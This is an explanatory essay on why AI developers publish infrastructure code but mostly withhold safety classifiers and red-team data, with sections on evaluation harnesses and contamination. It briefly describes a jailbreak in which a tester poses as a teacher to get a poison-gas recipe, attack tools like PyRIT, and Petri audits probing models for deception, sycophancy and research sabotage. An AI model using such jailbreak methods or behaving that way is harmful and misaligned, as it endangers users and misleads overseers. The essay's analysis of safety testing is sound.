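# Why competing AI developers share infrastructure code but rarely share safety tooling

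## What AI developers share and what they keep

Companies that train large AI models compete for customers, but they also depend on software their competitors wrote. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, acknowledges that it trains its models with PyTorch, a programming framework that began at Meta. PyTorch is infrastructure code, which is software for training, running or connecting models that does not decide what a model may say or do. Developers publish a good deal of this code but are more guarded with safety tooling, meaning the classifiers, attack data, tests, policies and monitoring software used to find or prevent harmful model behaviour. They describe much of their safety work in papers but mostly keep the versions that protect their own products private.

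The contrast is real, but it is narrower than it first looks, and seeing where it holds takes some vocabulary.

### The basic pieces

When a hardware shop's chatbot answers a customer's question, the model behind it repeatedly multiplies large grids of numbers, called matrices. A kernel is a small program that performs one such operation efficiently on a chip. DeepSeek's DeepGEMM, which a discussion thread titled *DeepSeek-R1* describes briefly, is a library of kernels for multiplying matrices in a compact 8-bit number format. A framework is the larger toolkit in which engineers write the whole model, much as an accountant uses a spreadsheet program without writing its addition routine.

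Before the chatbot goes live, the shop wants to know how well it answers. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test tasks, records its answers and scores them. The shop might use one to run five hundred old customer questions overnight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness from the task (one test, with defined inputs and a standard for success) and the grader (the logic that does the scoring). Because a harness works with anyone's questions, a company can share its harness and keep its questions private.

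A safety classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful, so that a system can block or review them. If a user asks a chatbot which two household products make a poisonous gas, the classifier should catch the question or, failing that, the answer. Red-team data are records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, with the model's responses and their labels. For example, one entry might record a tester getting the gas recipe by posing as a chemistry teacher writing a safety leaflet. Tricks like this are called jailbreaks.

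The last term is open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they are open if anyone can download them and run the model. The hardware shop could then run the chatbot on its own machine. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points out that open weights do not make the whole system open. It treats training data, training code, inference code (the software that runs a finished model), weights and safety filters as separate components, each more or less open. Its standard example of a mixed case is Meta's Llama models, for which Meta publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data. Llama's licence also requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. This clause does not affect the hardware shop and mainly restricts Meta's direct competitors, since few other companies are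 that large.

### Four degrees of sharing

People use the word "share" for arrangements that move very different things.

Once an artifact is publicly released, anyone, including competitors, can download it, and the publisher cannot take it back. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the public release of a safety classifier under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. Some attack software is public too. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), from the comparison site Agent Security Index, covers sixteen tools, ten of them open source. The ten include Microsoft's PyRIT, a framework for scripting attacks that run over several messages, and AI-Infra-Guard from the Chinese company Tencent, which tests AI agents and scans the software around them for known security holes.

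Under gated access, a developer releases a tool only to applicants who meet stated conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, introduced a classifier that detects images of such abuse. ROOST, which develops free safety software for online platforms, describes the terms in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier is free to organizations that apply and are approved, and they must have a way to review flagged material and report it to the American clearing house for such cases. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published the classifier's model card, a document on its data, training and testing, openly online, so even people who can't use the classifier can read about it.

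Companies exchange information confidentially, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers fund. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories of the forum's information-sharing agreement. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared material with one another that includes "jailbreak repositories". The update does not specify how much they shared or which company contributed what.

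A developer can also publish a method without its code or data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write plain-language rules about what is permitted and what is not, have a model generate examples from the rules, and train classifiers on the examples. The paper includes the rules and reports that the safeguard increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a footnote, the researchers say they "omit certain details to preserve system security". A competitor who wants the same protection still has to generate the data, train its own model and pay people to attack the result. Anthropic invited 405 participants to do so and offered rewards of up to $15,000.

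OpenAI has likewise described but not released Safety Reasoner, the internal classifier that gpt-oss-safeguard is derived from. It has explained how it trained the classifier to apply written policies and where the classifier is used in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

### Twelve artifacts

The table below lists artifacts from the large American developers and two Chinese ones, starting with infrastructure. Where no release date applies, the date column gives the month when someone looked ("checked") or gave an account ("reported").

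| Artifact | Developer | Degree of sharing | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEP, DeepGEMM and 3FS (communication, kernel and storage software) | DeepSeek | Public release | February 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Inference code for Llama 4 and Gemma 3 | Meta, Google | Public release | Checked February 2026 | Nobel and colleagues |
| Complete inference engine | DeepSeek | Withheld, with parts promised | April 2025 | DeepSeek |
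| Training code for Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and o4-mini | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Withheld | Checked February 2026 | Nobel and colleagues |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Public release | Version 1.1.0, September 2026 | Agent Security Index |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Public release | Version 4.6.9, November 2026 | Agent Security Index |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Public release | October 2025 | OpenAI |
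| Classifier for images of child sexual abuse | OpenAI | Gated access | November 2026 | ROOST |
| Content Safety API, for the same kind of material | Google | Gated access | Reported November 2026 | ROOST |
| Jailbreak repositories | Frontier Model Forum members | Confidential exchange | Reported February 2026 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | Method only | January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |
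| Safety Reasoner | OpenAI | Method only | October 2025 | OpenAI |

### Where the line runs

The claim that rivals share their infrastructure is too generous as it stands. Nobel and colleagues went through ten models from eight developers and found the training code private for nine of them. The exception was Nemotron-4 340B from Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips. Inference code was public for six models, and those are exactly the six with downloadable weights, as one would expect, since weights are of no use to anyone who cannot run them. For Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini the authors found neither kind of code. (They classed a component as private when a search of the usual places turned up nothing, so a stray release could have escaped them.)

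Companies publish parts of their infrastructure. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) records that the company set out to publish five code repositories, one a day, during a week in February 2025. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Mooncake, the system that serves its models to users, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. DeepSeek considered releasing its full inference engine but gave practical reasons for not doing so: the engine grew out of a year-old copy of a public project called vLLM, DeepSeek had customized it heavily for its own models, and it depended on other internal systems. The company offered design improvements and separate libraries instead, according to Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model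 deployment tech*.

The claim that safety tooling stays private also has many exceptions. Meta and OpenAI have both publicly released safety classifiers, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Nvidia publishes garak, a scanner that tests models for jailbreaks and data leaks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of written policies that developers can feed into gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, but OpenAI and Google generally do not.

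Even attack data is sometimes public. *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, describes two such collections: WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples for safety training, and WildGuardMix, with 92,000 labelled examples in 13 categories of risk. These releases show that publishing red-team data in bulk is possible, but they are weak evidence about what a company would do, because Ai2 opens its data, models and evaluation methods as a matter of policy.

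The table's public and withheld entries divide more cleanly by purpose than by whether they count as infrastructure or safety. The public entries are mostly tools that work with other people's models and rules. PyRIT can attack any chatbot, and gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy the user supplies. The withheld entries are systems that one company built around its own models and runs in its own products, whether to train, serve or police those models.

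Some of this withholding can be explained without secrecy. Anthropic trained its classifiers starting from Claude models, whose weights it does not release, so publishing the classifiers would have meant publishing a version of Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that is tied more closely to a particular model. Part of it reads the internal activity of the model it guards, so a competitor with a different model could not simply plug it in. DeepSeek had a similar problem with its inference engine. Because this difficulty affects both infrastructure and safety tooling, it can't explain why developers share one more than the other.

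Developers sometimes publish infrastructure that they run in production. DeepSeek lists its own V3 and R1 models among the uses of the 3FS storage system, and Moonshot runs Mooncake itself. But no safety entry in the table is the public release of a classifier that the developer identifies as its own main defence, or of a company's own current attack records. The nearest case is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, which did about as well as the internal Safety Reasoner on a moderation test set that the company had published in 2022, so OpenAI could evidently share the technique. It kept the production system and the detailed taxonomy that system applies. Monitoring records are even less open. In the survey by Nobel and colleagues, audit logs and ongoing performance figures were private for all ten models, including Nvidia's, though customers' privacy might be reason enough for that.

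The premise is defensible if it means that developers sometimes release the infrastructure they run and rarely release the safeguards they run. "Rarely" rests on selected examples, because nobody has made a complete count. The closest thing to one is an annual index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It measures disclosure, so a company can earn credit for describing its safeguards without releasing them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the researchers rewrote many of the indicators in between, so the two figures are not fully comparable. The survey by Nobel and colleagues has no column for safety filters.

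Informal lists are no more reliable. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a short inventory that cites papers from 2024, has the entry "Nothing" beside Microsoft, which now maintains PyRIT. The inventory covered help to outside safety researchers, and a different definition of help would have produced a different list. Any selection is also biased, because companies announce what they release. A classifier that its owner neither released nor described leaves no trace, which makes safety tooling look more widely shared than it is. Private exchanges between companies leave very little trace, which makes it look less widely shared.

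### Four candidate explanations

Commercial advantage is the obvious explanation, though its simplest form does not fit every case. Safeguards are expensive to build and run. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches it devoted as much as 16% of total computation to safety reasoning. A company that can run safeguards more cheaply, or with fewer wrongful refusals, has a reason to keep its methods from rivals. Critics use the term "safety hoarding" for withholding useful safety work for commercial or reputational reasons. But at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues published the techniques that made their classifiers more than 40 times cheaper to run than an earlier design of theirs, while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A company protecting its margins would have kept those savings secret. Commercial advantage may still explain the pattern if most of the expense lies in data, testing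 and tuning, because a company would then lose little by publishing the method alone.

Legal risk depends on what an artifact contains. Attack records may include customers' messages, instructions for weapons or images that are illegal to possess, while kernels contain none of these. Competitors who coordinate must also consider antitrust law, and the Frontier Model Forum stresses that its arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust rules. If the law limits sharing, companies should share code more readily than data, and share sensitive material only under conditions like those on OpenAI's child-protection classifier.

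Outside pressure could explain why so much safety work is published as documents. When governments, customers and journalists ask a company to show that it takes safety seriously, it can respond with a paper or a model card. Releasing a downloadable classifier would do little more to satisfy them. Wan and colleagues found that all five Forum members they scored ranked in the middle, and suggested that big companies want to avoid a bad placing but have little incentive to earn an outstanding one. This is a conjecture based on five companies, but it would roughly explain why companies describe their safety work at length and release few working tools.

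The remaining explanation is that publishing safety tools can help attackers. A kernel multiplies matrices equally well whether or not its source code is public, but an attacker with a copy of a safety classifier can privately test attacks until one succeeds. Red-team data can be even riskier, since a record of a successful jailbreak also shows how to carry one out. Philosophers and security researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and the Forum uses the same term for artifacts it considers too sensitive to publish.

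A company that withholds safety tooling to protect its commercial lead should worry most about rivals, while one that withholds it to keep its safeguards effective should worry most about the public, and might reasonably give a competitor its list of jailbreaks. The exchanges within the Forum fit the second motive better. Yet Anthropic has also published weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues described and illustrated two families of attack that beat the company's previous classifiers, in the same paper that introduced a stronger design. This suggests that disclosure is most dangerous while a safeguard is still in use, and becomes less so once its owner has something better.

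## Why rivals give away infrastructure code

Publishing a kernel doesn't weaken a developer's protections, but it gives competitors engineering work they would otherwise have had to pay for. A company needs a reason to do that.

### What comes back to the publisher

Suppose a company publishes the library of kernels it uses to run its models. Engineers elsewhere try it on workloads the company never tested, find bugs and send fixes. A chip maker that wants customers for a new processor adapts the library to that processor at its own expense. As more people use the library, students learn it, other programmers write software that works with it, and it becomes a standard. The company now pays for less of the upkeep and can hire people who already know its tools. New software from outside is also more likely to work with its systems.

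Giving code away may also help a company sell more of something else. Two products are complements if one becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper or better, as hotel rooms do when flights get cheaper. Good free kernels make chips more useful, which helps Nvidia, and make models cheaper to run, which helps anyone who sells access to models. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that a company can sensibly give software away if the extra profit on a complement exceeds the profit it gives up on the software. Most AI developers give up very little profit on the software, since they never sold their kernels or frameworks.

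Free riders will still take the code and contribute nothing. Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh argued in 2003 that contributors can nevertheless gain more than free riders, because they get code shaped to their own needs and learn from writing it. A company can also publish part of its work and keep the rest private, which Joachim Henkel called "selective revealing" in a 2006 study of firms that build the Linux operating system into their devices. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* that a company's contributors to a shared project often include a gatekeeper, who decides which code and information can be shared outside the company.

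Some of the gains from releasing code come at a competitor's expense. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* counts among these gains a surrounding set of products that deters customers from switching to a competitor. Nobel and colleagues cite Google's Android, whose open release attracted app makers and their customers without making it easier to compete with the operating system itself. They also interpret Meta's release of the Llama models as partly an attempt to turn models into a cheap commodity, which would hurt companies such as OpenAI that charge for access.

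### A rule for releasing code

These considerations fit into one inequality. A company should release a piece of infrastructure code when

**M + H + S + D > C**

Here M is the maintenance work the company saves, minus the work of cleaning up the code and answering outsiders. H is the value of easier hiring, and S is the value of having other people's products fit the company's own standard. D is the profit from added demand for the complement. C is the profit the company loses because the code saves its rivals money. C is usually much smaller than those savings, because a rival that saves a million dollars does not reduce the company's profit by a million dollars.

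In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $4 million a year on a kernel library. If it publishes the library, outsiders take over $1.2 million of the work, but reviewing their contributions costs $0.4 million, so M is $0.8 million. The developer also saves $0.3 million on training recruits (H) and $0.5 million by no longer having to convert outside tools to its own format (S). Better kernels attract more customers for its models, adding $1.2 million in profit (D). The benefits total $2.8 million. Three rivals save $2 million each by using the library, and the developer expects to lose 25 cents of profit for every dollar they save, because they spend the savings on lower prices or better models. C is therefore $1.5 million, which is less than the benefits, so the developer should publish.

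Suppose the library also contains an unpublished technique that cuts the cost of a $200 million training run by a fifth. Each rival would save another $40 million, which raises C by $30 million, so the company should keep the library to itself. If the rivals work out the technique on their own a year later, C falls back to $1.5 million and the company should share the library. The decision depends on how much the code would save rivals compared with what they can already get elsewhere.

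Outsiders cannot observe most of these terms, and many companies probably couldn't quantify them either. Someone with enough freedom to guess the numbers could make the rule fit any decision. The rule is more useful for predicting who will contribute to a shared project and which code will stay private.

### PyTorch and the fear of being stranded

Meta had released PyTorch by 2017 under the BSD-3 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code as long as they credit its authors. PyTorch later overtook Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that almost 70% of machine-learning papers that come with code now use PyTorch. Meta does not sell chips or rent out computers on any scale, so the complement argument explains less here than it would for Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pointed to the improvements that outside developers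 contribute.

Those improvements are real, but Meta still did most of the work. Up to 2024, Meta's employees made 71% of PyTorch's commits (individual sets of code changes), and employees of other companies made 18%. Osborne and colleagues found a similar split, roughly 80 to 20, in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers during the periods when a single company ran each project. If the outside share is a rough guide to how much maintenance work the company saves, hiring and standard-setting must account for much of the benefit.

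It also matters which outsiders contributed. The table shows selected companies from Yue and Nagle's count, which covers April 2020 to September 2023.

| Company | Type, as the researchers classed it | Contributors | Commits to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Owner until September 2022 | 1,402 | 52,851 |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | 65 | 4,028 |
| Quansight | Application developer | 22 | 3,703 |
| Google | Chip maker | 44 | 1,614 |
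| Microsoft | Cloud provider | 80 | 1,473 |
| Amazon | Cloud provider | 47 | 1,081 |
| Intel | Chip maker | 83 | 1,058 |
| AMD | Chip maker | 29 | 695 |
| OpenAI | Application developer | 5 | 41 |
| Tencent | Application developer | 7 | 31 |
| ByteDance | Application developer | 6 | 8 |

Google competes with Meta in advertising and in AI models, but its engineers contributed only what PyTorch needed to run on Google's own chips. OpenAI uses PyTorch and made 41 commits to it in three and a half years. PyTorch's development is therefore mostly a collaboration between Meta and companies that want to sell hardware to PyTorch's users, while other model developers mainly use the software.

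In September 2022 Meta handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software many companies depend on. The stated purpose was to attract code and money from other organizations. Amazon, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board at the start, and IBM, Intel, Hugging Face, Huawei and others followed in 2023. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the foundation manages the website and the code repository and pays for hosting and events, while the project keeps its own technical governance.

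The licence already let everyone use PyTorch, so it isn't obvious why this change should have mattered. Yue and Nagle explain it with what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a chip maker spends a year making its processor work with PyTorch. Meta could then decide that supporting the processor was too much trouble, and the year's work would be wasted. The chip maker could in theory fork the project, meaning copy it and develop it separately, but its customers would still be using the original. A company that only builds applications on PyTorch faces much less risk, because it depends on commands that all users share, which Meta is unlikely to change much. If fear of hold-up was keeping companies away, chip makers should have responded to the foundation more than application companies did.

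Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors month by month and compared chip makers with other companies. As a further check, they used outside contributors to TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. After Meta gave up control of PyTorch, participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. The increase came from chip makers, while cloud providers and application developers showed no change. Meta's own participation first rose and then dropped sharply, because contributing was less worthwhile once it no longer controlled the project. The total number of active contributors grew only slightly.

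The study covers a single event that affected every PyTorch contributor, so it had no unaffected group for comparison. Some companies also knew of the plan by spring 2022, and Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation. Still, few other explanations would predict a rise among chip makers but not among users, and the result held when the researchers added TensorFlow to the analysis.

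Meta kept some control over PyTorch. It takes the PyTorch code for its own products from the project's main version, and in July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to changes there. In May 2025 the foundation began hosting other projects, starting with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's tool for training large models, and vLLM, the public inference engine from which DeepSeek had built its own.

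### A protocol that needs its rivals

Unlike PyTorch, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) depends on competitors adopting it. If five AI assistants each needed a separate connector to each of a thousand outside services, such as calendars and databases, programmers would have to write 5,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 1,005. A calendar company will write a connector for one assistant if that assistant has enough users, but it has more reason to write one that works with all five.

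Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as PyTorch's. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had all adopted it. There were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that give an assistant access to a service's data and functions. Monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits exceeded 97 million. By July 2026 they had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), while the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put them close to half a billion. These figures overstate the number of people involved, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

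The complement is Claude, Anthropic's own assistant. Its directory listed over 75 connectors in December 2025 and more than 950 in July 2026, most of which Anthropic did not have to write. But Anthropic's competitors gained too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users' calls to outside tools through MCP had reached 98 times their January level by August. The starting level is not public, so this figure shows how fast usage grew more clearly than how large it became. Even so, OpenAI clearly benefits a lot from a protocol that its competitor designed.

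Sharing MCP helps Anthropic's rivals a great deal, because every new connector makes ChatGPT more useful as well. Anthropic could have kept the protocol for Claude, but then service providers would have had a smaller audience to build for, and OpenAI or Google might have offered them a larger one with a standard of their own. Anthropic could not have gained the larger audience without also helping its rivals, because both effects come from rivals using the protocol. A kernel library, by contrast, would save its owner money even if no competitor ever downloaded it.

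Rivals also contribute to MCP's design. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, wrote Tasks, an extension for long-running jobs. In April 2026 the project added an AWS engineer, Clare Liguori, to its core maintainers, who decide on changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That month she joined maintainers from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). This is closer to cooperation between direct competitors than anything in PyTorch's commit records.

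### What the foundation holds

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic said it wanted the protocol to remain a neutral and open standard. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed its agent, goose. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding "platinum" members, including Google and Microsoft, and puts the price of platinum membership at $350,000. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organizations, including China's Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

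Joining the foundation does not give a company control of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project explained that the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. MCP's existing maintainers stayed in place. Nobel and colleagues reasonably question how much such a move changes. They argue that older open-source foundations usually grew up around software that volunteers had written together, whereas AI companies design a project, write its rules and only then put it in a foundation, to broaden its adoption and legitimacy. Their two examples are PyTorch and MCP.

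The changes were mostly legal. Osborne and colleagues found that contributors to company-run projects worry about the owner changing the licence, for example by restricting commercial use once everyone depends on the code. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, lists a Linux Foundation entity as the copyright holder for one of MCP's software kits. The project has also begun moving from the MIT licence to Apache 2.0, which explicitly grants patent rights. A competitor therefore has less reason to fear that Anthropic will withdraw permission or sue over a patent.

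Some of the reassurance comes from MCP's procedures. Since July 2025, anyone has been able to propose a change through a formal process. A year later, the maintainers adopted a rule that features they plan to remove will keep working for at least twelve months. This eases the hold-up problem, because a company that has built on a feature knows it will have time to adapt. Anthropic could have adopted the rule without a foundation, but companies can more easily believe such a promise when several competitors share control over whether it is kept.

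### Triton and DeepSeek's kernels

OpenAI released Triton, a programming language for writing kernels, in July 2021 under the MIT licence. Kernel writers had mostly used CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which takes long practice to use well. Triton resembles Python and automates much of the difficult work, such as moving data between a chip's different kinds of memory. OpenAI said it wanted researchers with no CUDA experience to be able to write fast code.

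Triton, a language that began at OpenAI, soon became part of the software the company relies on. PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta, has depended on Triton since version 2.0, released in March 2023, which added a compiler that turns users' programs into Triton code for graphics chips. AMD's engineers have adapted Triton to AMD's chips. OpenAI still uses Triton, and in August 2025 it published Triton code for running its open-weight gpt-oss models.

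OpenAI probably had another motive as a buyer of computing power. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers who build their systems around CUDA find it hard to move away from Nvidia's hardware. If the same kernel runs on several makers' chips, those makers have to compete for OpenAI's business. The complement argument therefore also applies to OpenAI as a customer, because its models become more profitable as chips get cheaper. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but it benefits either way, and AMD has an obvious interest in doing part of the work.

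DeepSeek's February 2025 releases are harder to explain commercially. The company published its code under the MIT licence and described it as "small-but-sincere progress" by developers who wanted to share their work. One library, DeepEP, speeds up a kind of data transfer specific to models like DeepSeek's, which contain many specialized sub-networks, called experts, spread over many chips. The model uses only a few experts for each piece of text, so the chips constantly have to send data to one another. Another release, DualPipe, schedules training so that chips spend less time waiting.

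DeepSeek had less to lose than most developers by publishing its code. It already let anyone download its models, and it had described many of its methods in a technical report two months earlier, so skilled rivals could have rebuilt much of the code. It also had something to gain, because outsiders who improve DeepEP make DeepSeek's kind of model cheaper to run. vLLM's developers have since added support for DeepEP. In September 2025 DeepSeek published more kernels along with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, which suggests that the first releases were not just for publicity. This evidence fits the rule, but it fits equally well with the explanation that DeepSeek's engineers like publishing their work.

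### Why the newest training systems stay private

Nobel and colleagues found almost no public training code in their survey. This also fits the rule, because a new training system is about the worst candidate for release. It determines how a model learns from its data, and others can use the code to reproduce and improve on the results. A rival can save tens of millions of dollars on a single training run, as in the second invented example, while the publisher's lead is still valuable.

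Sharing a full training system also brings smaller benefits than sharing a kernel. Thousands of people can test a kernel on one chip, but very few can test software that coordinates tens of thousands of chips, and most of them work for competitors. A full training system also depends on its owner's other systems, as DeepSeek's inference engine did, so outsiders' fixes might not apply to the owner's version.

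Most of the exceptions involve companies that have an unusual complement or code they can share in parts. Nvidia sells more chips when more people can train models. DeepSeek published DualPipe as a component that others could use without adopting its whole system. Meta gave up control of PyTorch only after the framework had been public for about five years. Yue and Nagle suggest that control was worth less to Meta by then because it had become clearer how companies would make money from AI.

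Companies seldom publish their old training systems, even after the systems have stopped giving them a lead and publishing would do little to help competitors. This is probably because engineers would still have to spend time cleaning up and documenting the code, and few outsiders want to maintain or build on a system that its own developer has stopped using.

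## Why evaluation software is shared and test content is not

Developers often share their evaluation harnesses but keep many of their test questions private, even though the same teams use both for the same purpose. This makes harnesses and test questions a closer comparison than kernels and safety classifiers, which have little in common.

### What happens in an evaluation run

The documentation for *Inspect*, an evaluation harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a small test of security advice. One question is how to store users' passwords. The target answer is a strong hashing method with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt, which scrambles passwords so that a thief can't easily recover them. Inspect adds an instruction to answer in a few words and sends the prompt to the model. Because a right answer can take many forms, a grading model compares the reply with the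 target. Inspect then logs the question, the reply and the mark.

Some tests also need tools. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a hidden string of text on a computer, so Inspect gives it a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do any damage. The scorer only has to check whether the string appears in the model's answer.

The table separates the generic software in such a run from the content a company may want to keep.

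| Part of the run | Generic software | Content a company may want to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Code that loads questions from a file | The questions and target answers |
| Prompt template | Code that inserts each question | Templates that contain jailbreaks |
| Model call | Connections, retries, cost tracking | None |
| Tools and sandbox | Command line, browser, isolated computer | Files in the sandbox, such as the company's own code |
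| Scorer | Text matching, calls to a grading model | Grading instructions that give away the answer |
| Log | File format and viewer | Every question, reply and score |

A company that publishes a full log has published its questions too.

The UK AI Security Institute also keeps some of its test content private. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), a write-up of a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, describes the institute's internal package of jailbreaks, called sheppard, which testers can insert into an Inspect test as ordinary steps. The institute doesn't sell a chatbot, so commercial advantage is unlikely to be why it shares Inspect but not the jailbreaks.

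Hughes, Paleka and colleagues released the package *safety-research/safety-tooling* (2025). Despite its name, nearly all the changes it lists are infrastructure code. Most are for calling models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, and they include storing replies for reuse, sending requests in batches and logging what the requests cost.

### Inspect and its users

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024, and a September 2026 version, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, carries the permissive MIT licence. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now develops Inspect with the institute. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which announced a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure, reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals, a companion collection of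 over 200 ready-made tests. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only pre-approved people may now contribute code, but anyone can report a faulty test and upload logs showing the fault.

Independent evaluators have said the most about why they use Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* cites "features which would take us months to build ourselves" and praises Inspect's developers for implementing many requested features by the next morning. METR, another evaluator, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes to the code.

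The evidence about rival developers is weaker. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as adopters of Inspect, but he was reporting a talk by its creator. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute counted frontier labs among Inspect's first fifty or so contributors. Inspect can also run models from more than 20 providers, though this shows only that testers want to compare them. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic's own auditing tool, Petri, runs on Inspect.

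Shared harnesses existed before Inspect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had released its Language Model Evaluation Harness by 2021, and Hugging Face later used it to rank open-weight models on a public leaderboard. EleutherAI's harness mainly ran tests with fixed answers, whereas Inspect can also test models that use tools over many steps.

Evaluation harnesses are unusually well suited to sharing. They are tedious to maintain, and having a good one does not make a rival's model more capable. Companies also gain from using the same harness, because two teams that word a question differently can get different scores from the same model.

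### Petri

Petri tests for behaviour that a list of questions would probably miss, such as deceiving a user late in a long conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how it works. A tester supplies a seed, a short description of a situation. One built-in seed tests whether a model will flatter a user who is having a manic episode. A model called the auditor invents the user, writes the system prompt and converses for up to 30 turns with the target, the model under test. The auditor makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that justify each score.

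Anthropic used auditing agents when it and OpenAI tested each other's models, and in October 2025 it released a similar tool, Petri, with 111 scenarios. *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number to 181, and Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute more. These scenarios are test content, and anyone can read them.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in Petri's first release. A competitor could fairly question a test that Anthropic wrote and ran, and in which its own model came first. For the January 2026 comparison, Anthropic used models from Google and OpenAI, as well as its own, to judge the transcripts. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said this would help people see the results as neutral and credible, and compared the handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol.

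Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the UK AI Security Institute, which uses Petri as a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* add-on runs audits inside three competing coding products: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. That makes it easy for any of the three companies to test the others' products, but it isn't evidence that they do.

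### How a leaked question inflates a score

Once test questions are on the web, a developer can easily collect them by accident along with other training text. The model may then learn the answers without learning the skill they test, a problem known as contamination.

Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen. A fifth of the test, 100 questions, has leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. It answers 240 of the 400 unseen questions and 95 of the leaked ones, for a total of 335, or 67%. In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy on new questions, *c* the leaked share of the test and *r* the accuracy on leaked questions, then

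**measured score = (1 − c)a + cr**

and the inflation is c(r − a), here 0.2 × 0.35, or 7 percentage points. A rival that has seen none of the questions and scores 65% is the better model but ranks lower. Weaker models gain more: one with a true accuracy of 30% would score 43%. Making the test longer doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked.

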